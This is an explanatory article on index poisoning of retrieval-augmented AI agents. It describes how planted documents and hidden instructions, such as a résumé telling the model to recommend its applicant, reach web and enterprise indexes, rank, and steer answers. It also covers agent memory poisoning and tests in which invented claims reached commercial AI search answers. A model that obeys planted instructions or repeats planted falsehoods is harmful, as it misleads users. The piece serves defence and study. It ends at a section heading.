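# Index poisoning in retrieval-augmented AI agents: how unvetted documents enter an index and what makes them rank

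## What an index does and how a planted document affects a model

Index poisoning means getting a document into a search index so that searches on chosen questions return it and it misleads whoever reads the results. That reader used to be a person but is increasingly a language model, because many AI systems now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which they fetch passages from an outside collection when a question is asked and answer from them. The model gets general knowledge and fluent language from training, and the passages add information that training could not supply, such as last week's news or a company's own rules.

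This makes the collection part of the system's input, so anyone who can add a document to it may be able to change an answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attacker need not touch the model or the user's prompt. The survey covers 135 works. Of the 64 mainly about attacks, 42 study attacks that begin with content planted before any search takes place. Only 4 of the 56 mainly about defences study ones that act at that stage, by checking, tracing or removing what the collection holds.

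### One question, from search to answer

Suppose a company gives its support staff an AI agent, a language model that takes several steps towards a goal and can use tools such as search. Someone asks it, "What is our refund period?" The model's training is unlikely to have covered this company's rules, so the agent sends a query to the company's document store, which is the collection of documents the company searches, together with its index. The index returns the passages that score highest for the query, and the software adds the best few, called the top-k (k is often 5 or 10), to the model's input with the question. If those passages give the period as 30 days, the model will normally answer "30 days".

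An agent can repeat this loop, rewording its query when the first passages do not answer the question. In each round, the model receives only the passages the index returned, not the rest of the store. A RAG system treats each retrieved passage as trustworthy by default, as Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) observe in *TRIS*.

### How the index finds a passage

Going through every document for every question would take far too long, so search software does most of the work in advance. It builds an inverted index, a structure that maps each term to the documents containing it, much as the index of a book maps subjects to pages. Take a store of three one-line documents:

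1. Refund period: customers may claim a refund within 30 days.
2. Warranty period: two years from delivery.
3. Delivery takes three days.

For each term the index holds a posting list. Each entry in the list (a posting) names a document and gives the number of times the term occurs there. Part of the index looks like this:

| Term | Posting list (document, count) |
|---|---|
| refund | (1, 2) |
| period | (1, 1), (2, 1) |
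| delivery | (2, 1), (3, 1) |
| days | (1, 1), (3, 1) |

None of the three documents contains "what", "is" or "our", so those words have no lists. The software fetches the lists for "refund" and "period" and adds up a score for each document in them. Document 1 is in both lists and document 2 is in one. Document 3 is in neither, so the software does not score it.

The search method described in *Inverted Files for Text Search Engines*, a 2006 tutorial by Zobel and Moffat, relies on the fact that a document needs at least one of the query's terms to score above zero. According to the tutorial, a typical query term appears in 0.1% to 1% of the documents, so even in a collection of 12 million the software can skip nearly all of them. Document 1's score then depends on a formula, usually BM25, which weighs how rare the matching words are, how often they appear in the document, and how long the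 document is. These factors don't measure whether the document is true or even guarantee that it is relevant, since a document can contain every word of a query and still be about something else.

Word matching can also miss a passage that answers the refund question in different words, such as one headed "money-back window". Vector retrieval addresses this by comparing meanings. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The question goes through the same encoder or a matching one, and the software ranks passages by how close their lists are to the question's. Closeness is often measured by the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. This score doesn't measure accuracy either, so a passage with the wrong refund period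 scores about as high as one with the right period.

### The two conditions

Suppose someone who wants to influence the answers adds a fourth document to the store, one that gives the refund period as 90 days. This is a planted document. The support staff will see "90 days" only if two conditions described in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) are met. The retrieval condition is that the search returns the document among the top-k for the question. The generation condition is that the model, with the document in its input, gives the answer the attacker wanted. A document that the search leaves out has no effect on that question, however persuasive its text, and the model may still disregard one that the search returns.

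Changing a document to influence a model can make the document less likely to be retrieved. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested seven published methods of altering a product description so that a shopping assistant would recommend the product. Earlier tests had given the altered text directly to the model. Yin and colleagues first ran it through the index again, using descriptions that had originally ranked last among the ten candidates. About one in five dropped out of the ten. For the method that fared worst, the text added to steer the model had weakened the description's match with the shopper's query.

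A planted document can state a falsehood, such as the 90-day refund period, which the model repeats as it would any other passage. It can also contain an instruction to the model, which the model may follow as though it came from the user. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A filter can search for such instructions, which look out of place in a refund policy. But a false refund period looks like any other sentence of policy, so catching it requires someone who knows the correct figure or another record that contains it.

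Index poisoning also differs from training data poisoning, in which an attacker gets text into the material developers use to train a model. Training on that text slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Deleting the text afterwards does not reverse those changes, so the developers have to retrain the model or alter it in some other way. Index poisoning does not change the weights. Once the operator has deleted the planted document and every copy of it from the index, no later search can return it, although deletion does not undo answers already given or anything an agent did because of them. Index poisoning is also easier for the attacker, who needs access only to the collection, not to the training process.

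### Measuring exposure, ranking and success

Studies of index poisoning report several measures that are often confused with one another. Target exposure is the share of attacked questions for which at least one document planted for that question appears in the top-k results. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compute it over the first ten results in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*.

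nDCG@10 measures how well the first ten results place relevant documents near the top. In its simplest form, each relevant document adds 1/log₂(rank + 1) to a total, which is 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.5 at rank 3. Dividing that total by the largest one possible for the question gives a score from 0 to 1.

Suppose the company's store has grown, and two documents in it now answer the refund question correctly: the policy itself and a help page. A search returns ten results with the policy at rank 1 and the help page at rank 3. The two earn 1.5 between them, against a best possible 1.63, so nDCG@10 is 0.92. Planted documents at the top push both of them down:

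| Ten results | Ranks of the two correct documents | Target exposure for this question | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted | 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.92 |
| One planted document, at rank 1 | 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Five planted documents, at ranks 1 to 5 | 6 and 8 | 1 | 0.41 |

Exposure reaches its maximum with the first planted document, so it doesn't reflect the other four. nDCG@10 does, but it would also fall after a clumsy change to the index with no attacker involved. Both correct documents are still in the top ten in all three rows.

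Sung and colleagues found much the same pattern at scale. They attacked 300 queries over a collection of 5,183 scientific documents, assuming the attacker knew each query's exact wording. The search combined word matching and vectors to rank results. Exposure was 100% with either one or five planted documents per query. nDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality, fell from 0.465 before the attack to 0.328 with one planted document and 0.183 with five. With five, 54.7% of the queries still had a relevant document in the top ten, compared with 66.3% in the clean collection.

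A model can respond to such a mixture in different ways at the same target exposure. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) sort the outcomes into three: the model declines to answer, answers correctly, or gives the manipulated answer. The refund agent, given both "30 days" and "90 days", might do any of these.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's stated goal is met, but studies define that goal differently. Zou and colleagues count a success when the attacker's chosen answer occurs anywhere in the model's reply. Yin and colleagues count one when the product's title appears among the assistant's recommendations. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, show how much the definition can matter. They took 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions draw on more than one document, planted one passage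 for each, and saved the replies of a system without defences. By text matching, 60 of the 100 replies contained the planted answer. A second language model, acting as judge, found that only 35 endorsed it, and was unsure about 9. Text matching counts a reply as a success even if it mentions the planted claim only to dispute it, whereas the judge counts only endorsements. Readers therefore need to know what each paper counted before they can compare success rates.

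### From keyword spam to PoisonedRAG

People were manipulating search indexes long before language models read the results. Early web search engines scored pages by how often they contained the query's words, so sellers repeated those words. The textbook page *Spam*, on the site of Stanford's natural language processing group, gives the example of a page that repeats "maui golf real estate" many times to attract buyers of property on Hawaiian golf courses. Brin and Page (1998), describing the search engine that became Google, complained that some advertisers were already taking measures to mislead automated search engines. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) classified the varieties of spam and gave a definition that still applies, actions intended to mislead search engines into ranking pages higher than they deserve. A person looking at ten links could skip the spam, but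 the user of an agent often gets a single answer and may never open the passages behind it.

Zou posted the first version of *PoisonedRAG* in February 2024, and USENIX Security published the final version in August 2025. The paper describes its attack as the first of this kind on RAG. The experiments used three public collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, two from Wikipedia and one from web pages. For each collection, the researchers chose 100 questions with short factual answers, picked a wrong answer to each, and added five planted texts per question. In the main setting, the attacker could not see the collection, query the model or inspect the retriever. The system used vector search to retrieve five texts and passed them to the model. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions on the three collections. Across all eight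 models in the study, all from 2023 or earlier, the figures ranged from 88% to 99%.

In the smallest collection, the five planted texts make up only about two in every million, but what matters to the model is their share of its input, where they took between 89% and 100% of the five places. The model usually had little or no genuine text to contradict the false answer. Retrieving 50 texts instead of five still returned nearly all the planted ones, but the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. That is still a high rate for an input that was about nine-tenths genuine. Munir and colleagues also retrieved 50 passages when they repeated the attack with a different model, and measured 87% success on HotpotQA, so the size of the effect varies with the set-up.

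The comparison attacks in *PoisonedRAG* support the two conditions. Texts written only to be retrieved took all five places but produced the attacker's answer for only 2% to 6% of questions. They contained no false answer for the model to repeat, so they are an extreme case of exposure without harm. Planted instructions produced the attacker's answer for 62%, 93% and 71% of questions on the three collections, less often than planted falsehoods did.

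The attack's success rate dropped to 72%, 58% and 52% against an agent that searched in several steps. The paper does not explain the drop. One plausible reason is that an agent writes its own queries, so the index no longer receives the wording the attacker prepared for. Rewording the questions in the ordinary system also lowered success, but only to between 79% and 93%.

In a smaller test, Zou and colleagues asked the poisoned system 1,000 questions unrelated to the attack. Planted texts appeared in the results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. An operator who checks quality on a general sample of questions would most likely see nothing wrong.

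All of this took place in a simplified setting. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* that most poisoning studies search whole documents in a single pass. Working systems commonly cut documents into chunks, index each chunk separately, and send the first results through a reranker, a slower model that reorders them. Many of the published attacks that Nie and colleagues tested in such a system still scored well in the first search but lost much of their effect at the reranker.

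## How documents enter a web search index and an agent's document store

A planted document can affect an answer only once it is in the index. A web search engine finds pages automatically, so anyone who publishes a page has some chance of getting it indexed. A document store contains only what its operator, or software the operator set up, copies into it. Neither system normally checks whether a document is true, but they differ in what they do check and in who can add documents.

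### How a web page reaches the index

There is no central register of web pages, so a search engine has to discover them. According to Google's guide to how Search works, its software revisits pages it already knows, follows links from them to new ones, and reads lists of pages (sitemaps) that site owners submit. The vast majority of pages in its results were found without anyone submitting them by hand. When the engine first discovers a page, it has only the address, so it can't yet evaluate the text or check who wrote it.

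A program called a crawler then requests the page from its server. An algorithm determines which sites Google's crawler visits, how often, and how many pages it fetches from each. A site's owner can put pages off limits in a file called robots.txt, and the crawler can't reach pages that need a login. These access checks protect the site but don't hinder someone who wants a page indexed.

Most pages now travel over HTTPS, a secure form of web connection. When a crawler connects, the server presents a certificate showing that it acts for the domain name in the address, and encryption stops anyone along the way from altering the page. Neither protection checks whether the page's claims are true, so a shop can publish a false refund period over HTTPS. The certificate also doesn't show that the domain still belongs to the people who built its reputation, since anyone who buys an expired domain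 can get a new certificate for it.

Parsing turns the fetched file into text. Many sites load their text with JavaScript, so Google opens the page in a recent version of Chrome and runs the scripts before processing the words, the title and the descriptions attached to images. This step depends on whether the software can read the page's format. The extracted text can differ from what a visitor sees. For example, a parser extracts white text on a white background, which a visitor can't see. Some sites also send the crawler a different page from the one they send to visitors, which is called cloaking. A search engine needs separate checks to detect hidden text and cloaking.

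The web is also full of copies. Google groups pages with similar content and shows in its results the one that best represents the group, called the canonical page. It can still show the others in particular cases, such as a search from a phone. This grouping makes it harder to fill the results by publishing one page on fifty sites. But Google compares the pages' text, so pages that make the same false claim in quite different words may not be grouped together. The canonical page also need not be the original or the most accurate copy.

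Even then, Google doesn't guarantee that it will index the page, and low-quality content is one of the common reasons it gives for leaving a page out. Quality here means how useful the page seems, so a clear, well-organised page with a wrong number in it may still be indexed.

### Why merging cannot catch a planted document

Pages that get this far go into the index. The postings for a large collection don't fit in a computer's memory, so indexing software commonly works in batches, a method Zobel and Moffat describe in their tutorial. The software reads documents until its memory is full, writes out a partial index with the terms in order, clears the memory and starts on the next batch. Later it merges the partial indexes into one.

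To see how a planted document enters the three-line store from the previous section, suppose the documents arrive in two batches. The first contains documents 1 and 2, and the second contains document 3 and the planted document 4. Document 4 gives the refund period as 90 days and uses the words "refund", "period" and "days" once each.

| Term | First partial index | Second partial index | After merging |
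|---|---|---|---|
| days | (1, 1) | (3, 1), (4, 1) | (1, 1), (3, 1), (4, 1) |
| delivery | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 1), (3, 1) |
| period | (1, 1), (2, 1) | (4, 1) | (1, 1), (2, 1), (4, 1) |
| refund | (1, 2) | (4, 1) | (1, 2), (4, 1) |

To merge the partial indexes, the software goes through the terms in order, takes each term's list from every partial index, and arranges the entries by document number. Here the batches followed the document numbering, so it only has to write one list after the other. For the planted document, it handles only the entry (4, 1), a document number and a count. If the index treats numbers as terms, "30" and "90" have posting lists too, but those lists show only which documents contain each number, not which number is right.

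The software that merges index batches doesn't have the documents' original text, and rereading it would slow a process designed to run straight through sorted files. A growing index goes through many merges, so the same posting may be merged several times. Any content check therefore has to happen before a document enters its first batch or when a search returns it. The same applies to vector indexes, because the software places each new embedding according to its numerical values.

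In the last step, serving results, Google ranks the matching pages by what it says are hundreds of factors, which can include the user's location, language and device. Search engines also use evidence from outside the page, above all links. PageRank, an early innovation in Google's ranking, gives a page a higher score when many pages link to it, especially if those pages score highly themselves. A link suggests that someone with another website found the page worth pointing to, but that person may have been paid to add it.

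### Google's controls on spam

Publishing a false page does not guarantee that it will appear in search results, because search engines also act against spam. They don't authenticate what a page claims, but they decline to index many pages, lower the ranking of others and take manual action against particular sites.

Google's systems find 40 billion spammy pages every day, according to its *Detecting spam to bring you relevant and reliable results*. Automated systems detect the vast majority of spam, and a team of reviewers handles the rest. One automated system, SpamBrain, uses AI, and Google updates it periodically to catch new types of spam. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results, and its owner can fix the problem and ask for reconsideration. Since April 2026, a user complaint can also lead to manual action, according to Google's *Latest documentation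 updates*.

These are Google's own statements, and they omit the most important figure here, how much manipulation its systems miss. Google has a reason to share little detail. It says that after its founders published their paper on PageRank, spammers started paying each other for links.

Several rules in Google's spam policies concern people who exploit a reputation that someone else built. One prohibits buying an expired domain and using it mainly to manipulate rankings, such as by putting casino content on a former elementary school's site. Another covers pages that hackers add to someone else's site. The policies also prohibit cloaking and text that only a search engine can see.

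Google generally presumes that a page, even a new one, matches the overall quality of the other pages on its domain, so a planted page on a respected site starts with an advantage. Google's site reputation policy targets outside content that a site publishes mainly to exploit this advantage. For people searching outside the European Economic Area, the page may be subject to a manual action. For those searching inside it, Google may instead separate the page from the main domain and let it rank on its own merits. Forums and comment sections do not in themselves violate the policy, although anyone can write in them.

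In 2026 Google extended the text of these policies to AI answers, a change it dates to May 15 and describes as a clarification. Its definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search, such as AI Overview summaries. Under Google's guide to AI features, creating separate content for every variation of a search is a violation if the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses. These variations include "fan-out" queries, the additional searches that an AI feature runs to answer one question. Someone who publishes a page for each of those searches is trying to meet the retrieval condition many times.

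Google Search's rules depend on a page's purpose and the techniques it uses, and hardly at all on its accuracy. A shop owner who publishes an outdated refund period by mistake breaks no rule. Publishing a false one to mislead an AI system is a violation, but Google must first recognise that purpose, and a single well-written page gives little evidence of it. Planted pages have reached AI answers despite these controls. The rules apply only to Google Search, so they don't protect a company whose agent reads the same page from the company's own document store.

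### How documents get into an agent's store

A document store goes through the same steps on a smaller scale. For discovery, the operator configures a list of sources. A connector often does the fetching. This program logs in to a wiki, shared drive or ticketing system and copies new and changed documents at set times. A document passes the access check if the connector's account can read it. Parsing extracts text from PDFs, slides and emails. Unless the operator adds a step to remove duplicates, the store indexes every copy it receives. Software then builds and merges the index much as it would for the web, and a search can return a document before anyone has read it.

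OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* identifies insiders, prompts, the data an operator initially loads, and unverified suppliers as possible sources of poisoned data. In practice, where a document comes from often depends on a decision that nobody considered a security decision, such as which folders to connect.

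Shared drives and wikis are the most ordinary case. Once the operator connects one, anyone who can edit its pages can change what the agent reads, starting the next time the system copies them into the index. Nobody gave these editors access to the index, and many won't know it exists. A file in an old folder that the whole company can edit enters the index just as the current policy manual does.

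Uploaded documents can come from people with an interest in the outcome. OWASP gives the example of a job applicant whose résumé contains hidden text instructing the model to recommend them. The screening system extracts the hidden text along with the rest, and the model later follows the instruction. OWASP recommends using extraction tools that ignore formatting and detect hidden content, and checking every document before it enters the store. These measures would stop the hidden instruction but not a made-up job listed in visible text.

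If a company indexes its support tickets, a customer can add text to the document store by sending an email. The company may index old tickets because they contain solutions that its manuals lack. But tickets also contain whatever customers wrote, including mistaken beliefs about the company's rules. If a customer writes that a salesperson promised a refund within 90 days, that sentence is a good match for a question about refunds, whether the customer was lying, was confused or accurately reported a salesperson's mistake.

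A web page can change between the time someone checks it and the time it is scraped. Joint guidance on AI data security from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies (NSA, 2025) describes two attacks on collections built from the web. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys domains that have expired since a curator published a list of web addresses, and then controls what later users of the list download from them. The agencies estimate that buying enough of a dataset's domains to poison it effectively often costs about $1,000, and in some cases as little as $60. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot preserves the edit even if volunteers soon undo it. According to an analysis the agencies cite, up to 6.5% of Wikipedia is vulnerable to this attack.

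The agencies are mainly concerned with training data, but a document store that fetches pages from a fixed list of addresses also depends on who owns those addresses at the time. A store that copies a public site on a predictable schedule has the same weakness as the snapshots. Scraped copies don't include a search engine's information about a page. If Google later lowers a site's ranking for spam, the copy in the company's store remains and scores as before.

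Some suppliers offer collections with the embeddings already computed, which saves the buyer from running an encoder over millions of passages. The buyer then has to trust the embeddings as well as the text. Staff can read the text but not the embeddings, which vector retrieval uses to rank passages. A buyer with access to the same encoder can recompute a sample to check whether the supplied embeddings match the text. The NSA guidance also recommends comparing the download with a hash from the curator. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different one. A match shows that the buyer has the file the curator released, but not that the curator chose its contents well.

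The last route is the agent's own memory. Many agents save notes, such as a customer's preferences or the steps that solved a problem, and search them in later sessions. AgentPoison, published in 2024, was an early demonstration that this memory can be poisoned. Xu and colleagues group it with two other attacks, MemoryGraft and MINJA. All three plant records that influence what an agent later retrieves, plans or does. A misleading web page may affect only the answer the agent bases on it, but if the agent also saves a note of what it read, the claim comes back in later sessions as part of the agent's own records, even if the page has been deleted.

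An agent can poison its own memory without an attacker by saving a mistake. On May 1, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced guidance on AI agents that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from four other countries (CISA, 2026). The guidance includes a scenario of a related failure, in which agents produce false output after a partial breakdown and other agents later in the workflow accept it as true.

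### What a store lacks and what it has

A typical document store has fewer defences than a web search engine. It has no spam team and no members of the public reporting bad pages. Links give a web engine evidence from outside the page, but they are scarce or meaningless in a folder of PDFs. A web engine can also compare a suspicious page with billions of others, whereas a company's store may contain only one or two documents about refunds. A planted document about refunds would then have few genuine documents to be compared with, and few to compete with for a place in the top-k results.

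However, the operator has advantages that no web search engine has. Google can't ask the author of each page who they are, but a company can usually find out who owns a document on its own systems. Its access lists already record who may read and edit each folder. At least some of its sources often receive few enough new documents for people to read them all. The operator also knows what the store is for, so it can decide that only the finance department's pages count as sources about refunds, whereas a public search engine could hardly make a rule like that for every subject on the web.

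Companies commonly use access lists to control who can read a document, since leaks are the familiar worry. OWASP likewise recommends strict partitions in the store so that one group's searches don't return another group's documents. For index poisoning, who can edit a document matters more. It is safe to let everyone in the company read a refund policy, but not to let everyone edit it.

### Choosing what to let in

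Current guidance agrees fairly well on what operators should do when documents enter an index. OWASP recommends accepting data only from trusted and verified sources, validating and tagging it, and keeping retrieval logs that no one can alter. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of risks on August 3, 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the new edition ranks vector and embedding weaknesses ninth of ten. They ranked eighth in 2025. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says that the scope of this category has not changed, so the 2025 advice remains a reasonable guide.

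The ranking is weak evidence of how often people attack document stores. According to Invicti, three-quarters of the ranking's weight comes from a vote among practitioners and the rest from 7,714 recorded incidents. Poisoned documents can also fall under other entries on the list, such as prompt injection.

This kind of guidance rests more on general security practice than on experiments with document stores. Few of the defence papers in Xu and colleagues' survey concentrate on the collection itself, and half of those are about tracing a bad answer back to the passages responsible. The main options and their drawbacks are therefore worth reviewing.

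The simplest way to keep unvetted documents out of a store is to limit its sources. A store that contains only the policy manual can't return a customer's email. But the agent then can't answer questions that the manual omits, and users may turn to a less careful tool. For collections crawled from the open web, the NSA doubts in its guidance that picking trusted domains is enough, since such choices are ad hoc. It suggests relying on consensus instead, such as by accepting a statement only if it appears on many different websites, because an attacker would then have to poison many of them. That makes sense for widely known facts, but it would be a bad rule for a company's refund period, because the company is the only authoritative source and many websites may repeat an old figure.

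An operator who needs less reliable material can put it in a separate index. The agent then searches the official documents first and uses the second index only for certain kinds of question, or labels the results that come from it. A planted ticket can't push the refund policy out of the top-k because the two are never ranked together. But someone has to decide which questions go to which index, and software that sorts them will make mistakes. Running two searches also takes longer, and their scores may not be comparable, since BM25 calculates how rare a word is from the collection it is searching. Xu and colleagues mention a less strict approach, RA-RAG, which weights sources by credibility. Both approaches depend on the operator's judgment of the sources, and a planted document that gets into a trusted source benefits from that trust.

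Restricting write access reduces the number of people who could plant a document and the number of accounts an attacker could steal to plant one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call for strict least privilege, which means giving each person, program or agent only the access its task requires. For a document store, this suggests that a connector should be able to read a source but not edit it, and that an agent that answers from the policy index should not be able to write to that index.

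Permissions also need checking more than once. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an agent that handles support tickets relies on permission decisions it saved at start-up, and an attacker who takes over a third-party component uses them to reach account functions that should have required a fresh check. Similarly, a connector may keep copying a folder based on an old permission check after the folder's owner has opened it to everyone. Tight write access reduces the number of people who can correct documents, so they go out of date, and an outdated policy misleads the model just as a planted one does. Restricting access also does little to stop a malicious insider who needs it for their job.

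Provenance is a record of where a document came from, who could change it and when the store indexed it. The NSA guidance recommends logging the path data takes through an AI system in a signed record that people can add to but not alter. RAND's *Data Provenance* adds that trust filters can use this kind of information to help keep unvetted documents out of a model's answers. Provenance supports other controls but doesn't stop a planted document by itself. Operators must know where each document came from to separate sources or later remove everything that came from a bad one.

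To keep such records, each connector has to pass the information on, and the software that cuts documents into chunks has to preserve it. Older documents may have no reliable record. Even a complete record doesn't establish a document's quality. For example, according to the NSA guidance, content credentials, which are signed records attached to images and other media, help in judging authenticity but don't show whether the content is true.

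Quarantine means holding a new document back until it has passed certain checks. An automatic check can look for hidden text, instructions addressed to a model, near-copies of other documents, or unusual overlap with the wording of likely questions. The delay itself also offers some protection. The NSA guidance advises sites like Wikipedia to freeze edits before a snapshot for long enough to review them, or to take snapshots in random order, because an attacker then has to keep an edit in place for longer. An operator can do much the same by waiting a few days before indexing a changed page, though this also delays true and urgent news.

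Automatic checks can also miss planted texts. Xu and colleagues point out that recent ones are fluent and fit in with the collection around them, while many defences assume that poisoned text will look abnormal.

Human approval is the option most likely to catch a plausible falsehood, provided the reviewer knows the subject. Someone in the finance department will notice an incorrect 90-day refund period, but a general administrator who checks documents for tone and formatting probably won't. Reviewers are also slow, and they read less carefully when nearly everything they see is fine. Whether approval is practical depends mostly on how much there is to read, which an operator can work out in advance.

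### Auditing a help-desk agent

Suppose the company from the refund example sells kitchen appliances, and its help-desk agent searches one document store built from three sources. The numbers here are invented, but any operator can collect the real ones in an afternoon or two.

| Source | Who can change the text | New or changed items a week | Checks before indexing | Time to review everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
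| Policy wiki | All 400 employees | 10 | None | 1 hour 40 minutes, at 10 minutes each |
| Closed support tickets | Customers and support staff | 1,200 | Software removes phone numbers and addresses | 60 hours, at 3 minutes each |
| Manufacturers' web pages | 20 manufacturers, and whoever takes over one of their domains | 150 | Software confirms a secure connection | 12 hours 30 minutes, at 5 minutes each |

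Based on the table, the wiki seems to be the best place to start, although the agent's owners were most worried about the web pages. The agent relies on the wiki for refunds and warranties, all 400 employees can edit it although only six are responsible for its contents, and nobody checks the changes. It also takes the least work to fix. The company restricts editing to those six and has a second member of the group approve each change, which takes less than two hours a week. Other employees can still suggest corrections, but they have to wait for one of the six to make them.

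Approving every ticket would take one and a half full-time employees. The existing software protects customers' privacy but does nothing about false statements. So the company takes the tickets out of the store and asks support staff to write a short solution note whenever a problem recurs. That produces about 30 notes a week, which a supervisor can review in two and a half hours at five minutes each. The notes go into a separate index that the agent uses only for technical problems.

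Indexing tidy notes instead of customers' complaints can make relevant material harder to find. Customers describe faults in their own words, so a new customer's question may match an old complaint better than a note. Rare problems may never get a note.

For the manufacturers' pages, the secure connection shows only that each page came from a server acting for the manufacturer's domain. The company keeps a fixed list of the 20 domains and checks regularly whether any has changed hands. It stores a hash of each page to detect changes and holds changed pages for three days. A product recall can't wait that long, so a supervisor can release a page at once. Staff read only the changes to safety instructions, about 20 a week, which takes another hour and 40 minutes. The other 130 changed pages go in unread, which the company accepts because a wrong cleaning tip would do little harm.

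The arrangement takes a little under six hours a week, compared with about 74 for reading everything. It also makes errors such as the false 90-day refund period less likely to reach the agent's answers. Before the audit, any employee could have put that period in the wiki, and any customer could have put it in a ticket. It could also have come from a manufacturer's page that accurately gives 90 days to people who buy from the manufacturer directly, which doesn't apply to this company's customers. After the audit, the agent answers refund questions from the wiki alone, so it would give the false period only if two of the six people who know the real one let it through.

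The table also omits a fourth source, which the company finds only when it asks what else the agent can search. The agent has been saving notes from its conversations with staff and consulting them in later sessions. The company turns this feature off until someone can review the notes.

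## Planted pages that have reached AI answers

Nobody can decide what goes on the open web the way the kitchen-appliance company could decide what went into its document store. The risk to an agent that searches the web therefore depends on how often planted pages get past search engines' spam controls and into answers. Researchers have tested this by publishing harmless made-up claims and then asking real AI products about them. Scammers have also been planting false phone numbers.

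A planted claim can appear in an answer because the product retrieved the page when it answered or because its model had learned the claim in training. Blocking the page helps only if the product retrieves it. If an answer links to a page published the day before, the product must have retrieved that page, because training a model takes far longer than a day. If an answer repeats a claim from an old page without linking to it, either explanation is possible.

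### An invented concept on ten search products

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested four AI search products that mainly serve the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and six that mainly serve the Chinese-language web, such as ByteDance's Doubao. In April 2026 the researchers opened ordinary accounts on nine public sites. On each site they published one article about an invented concept, one about an invented product, and one taking a side in a real debate about technology. The articles contained distinctive made-up details that the researchers could recognise in an answer. Before publishing, they checked that none of the ten products gave a substantive answer about the invented subjects.

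Within a week, eight of the ten products had cited an article about the invented concept, including all four English-web tools. Articles about the other two subjects did much worse, as Southern (2026) also reported in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. In that week, only three products cited the articles about the invented product, and three cited those about the debate. Perplexity was the only English-web tool to cite either set, and it cited only the debate articles, in 4 of 35 answers.

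The results for the invented concept varied widely between the English-web tools:

| Product | Answers, from the day of its first citation | Answers that cited a planted article | Answers that repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 32 | 30 | 17 |
| Google AI | 33 | 15 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 7 | 2 |

These counts leave out the days before each product first cited an article, so they overstate the effect over the whole week. Of all 1,004 answers that week, across three subjects and ten products, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. Counting citations alone would also overstate how much the planted articles affected Perplexity's answers, which linked to them 13 times without repeating any of their distinctive claims.

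Liu and colleagues then repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, publishing one post about each on three sites. Of the 2,100 answers they collected, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated a planted detail. One subject never appeared. The others each appeared on three to eight of the ten products, typically about half, so the first result wasn't a fluke.

The products clearly retrieved these pages at answer time. Doubao cited the invented concept one day after publication. The researchers deleted their articles after day 11, but Doubao kept citing them for the remaining four days of the test, probably from a cached copy or an index it had not yet refreshed.

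### One page for each subject

In the Fudan University test, several articles supported each invention. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that a single page can be enough. A data void is a subject on which a search finds little or no reliable material. The researchers, at New York University Abu Dhabi, created 56 of them, such as a new term with a made-up meaning or an absurd claim about a trade show, and published one page about each. They then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, giving 504 combinations of page, product and tone.

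The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a cited source. Sceptical wording lowered the rate only slightly, and the three products showed no large difference. Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited a planted page included a warning that the material might be unreliable.

These questions favoured the attacker because they contained the invented term or claim. Guerra and colleagues assume that someone has already mentioned it to the user, perhaps in a forum, and that the user then looks it up. The study doesn't cover broader questions, such as a parent asking which supplements are safe for children rather than asking about one oddly named supplement.

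### The site matters as much as the page

Most web pages have little chance of appearing in an AI answer, even on an obscure subject. Guerra and colleagues put 20 of their pages on an established domain, put 21 on new sites and submitted them to Google by hand, and left 15 on new sites for crawlers to find. In the first two groups, the planted page appeared in 42.3% of answers. The overall rate was 31%, so the 15 pages in the last group must have almost never appeared.

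Liu and colleagues saw the same thing when they published matching articles about little-known places on sites that AI search tools often cite and on sites the tools rarely cite. An article on an often-cited site always appeared first. On one rarely cited site, it took 20 posts to get any result, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got no citation within a week.

AI tools often cite sites that are not hard to write on. Liu and colleagues asked ten AI products 120 questions and collected 17,211 citations. The 20 most-cited domains received between 20.5% and 70.8% of the citations, depending on the product. The researchers then tried to publish on 22 platforms tied to frequently cited domains, and 15 had only low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting.

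Some businesses sell generative engine optimisation, which means getting a client's material into AI answers. The researchers paid one vendor $14 to promote an invented research technique. The vendor put up 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes, and within the next hour Doubao cited one of them and repeated its made-up details. The test covered one purchase and one AI product, so it shows that the service can work but not how often.

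### Comments on pages that already rank

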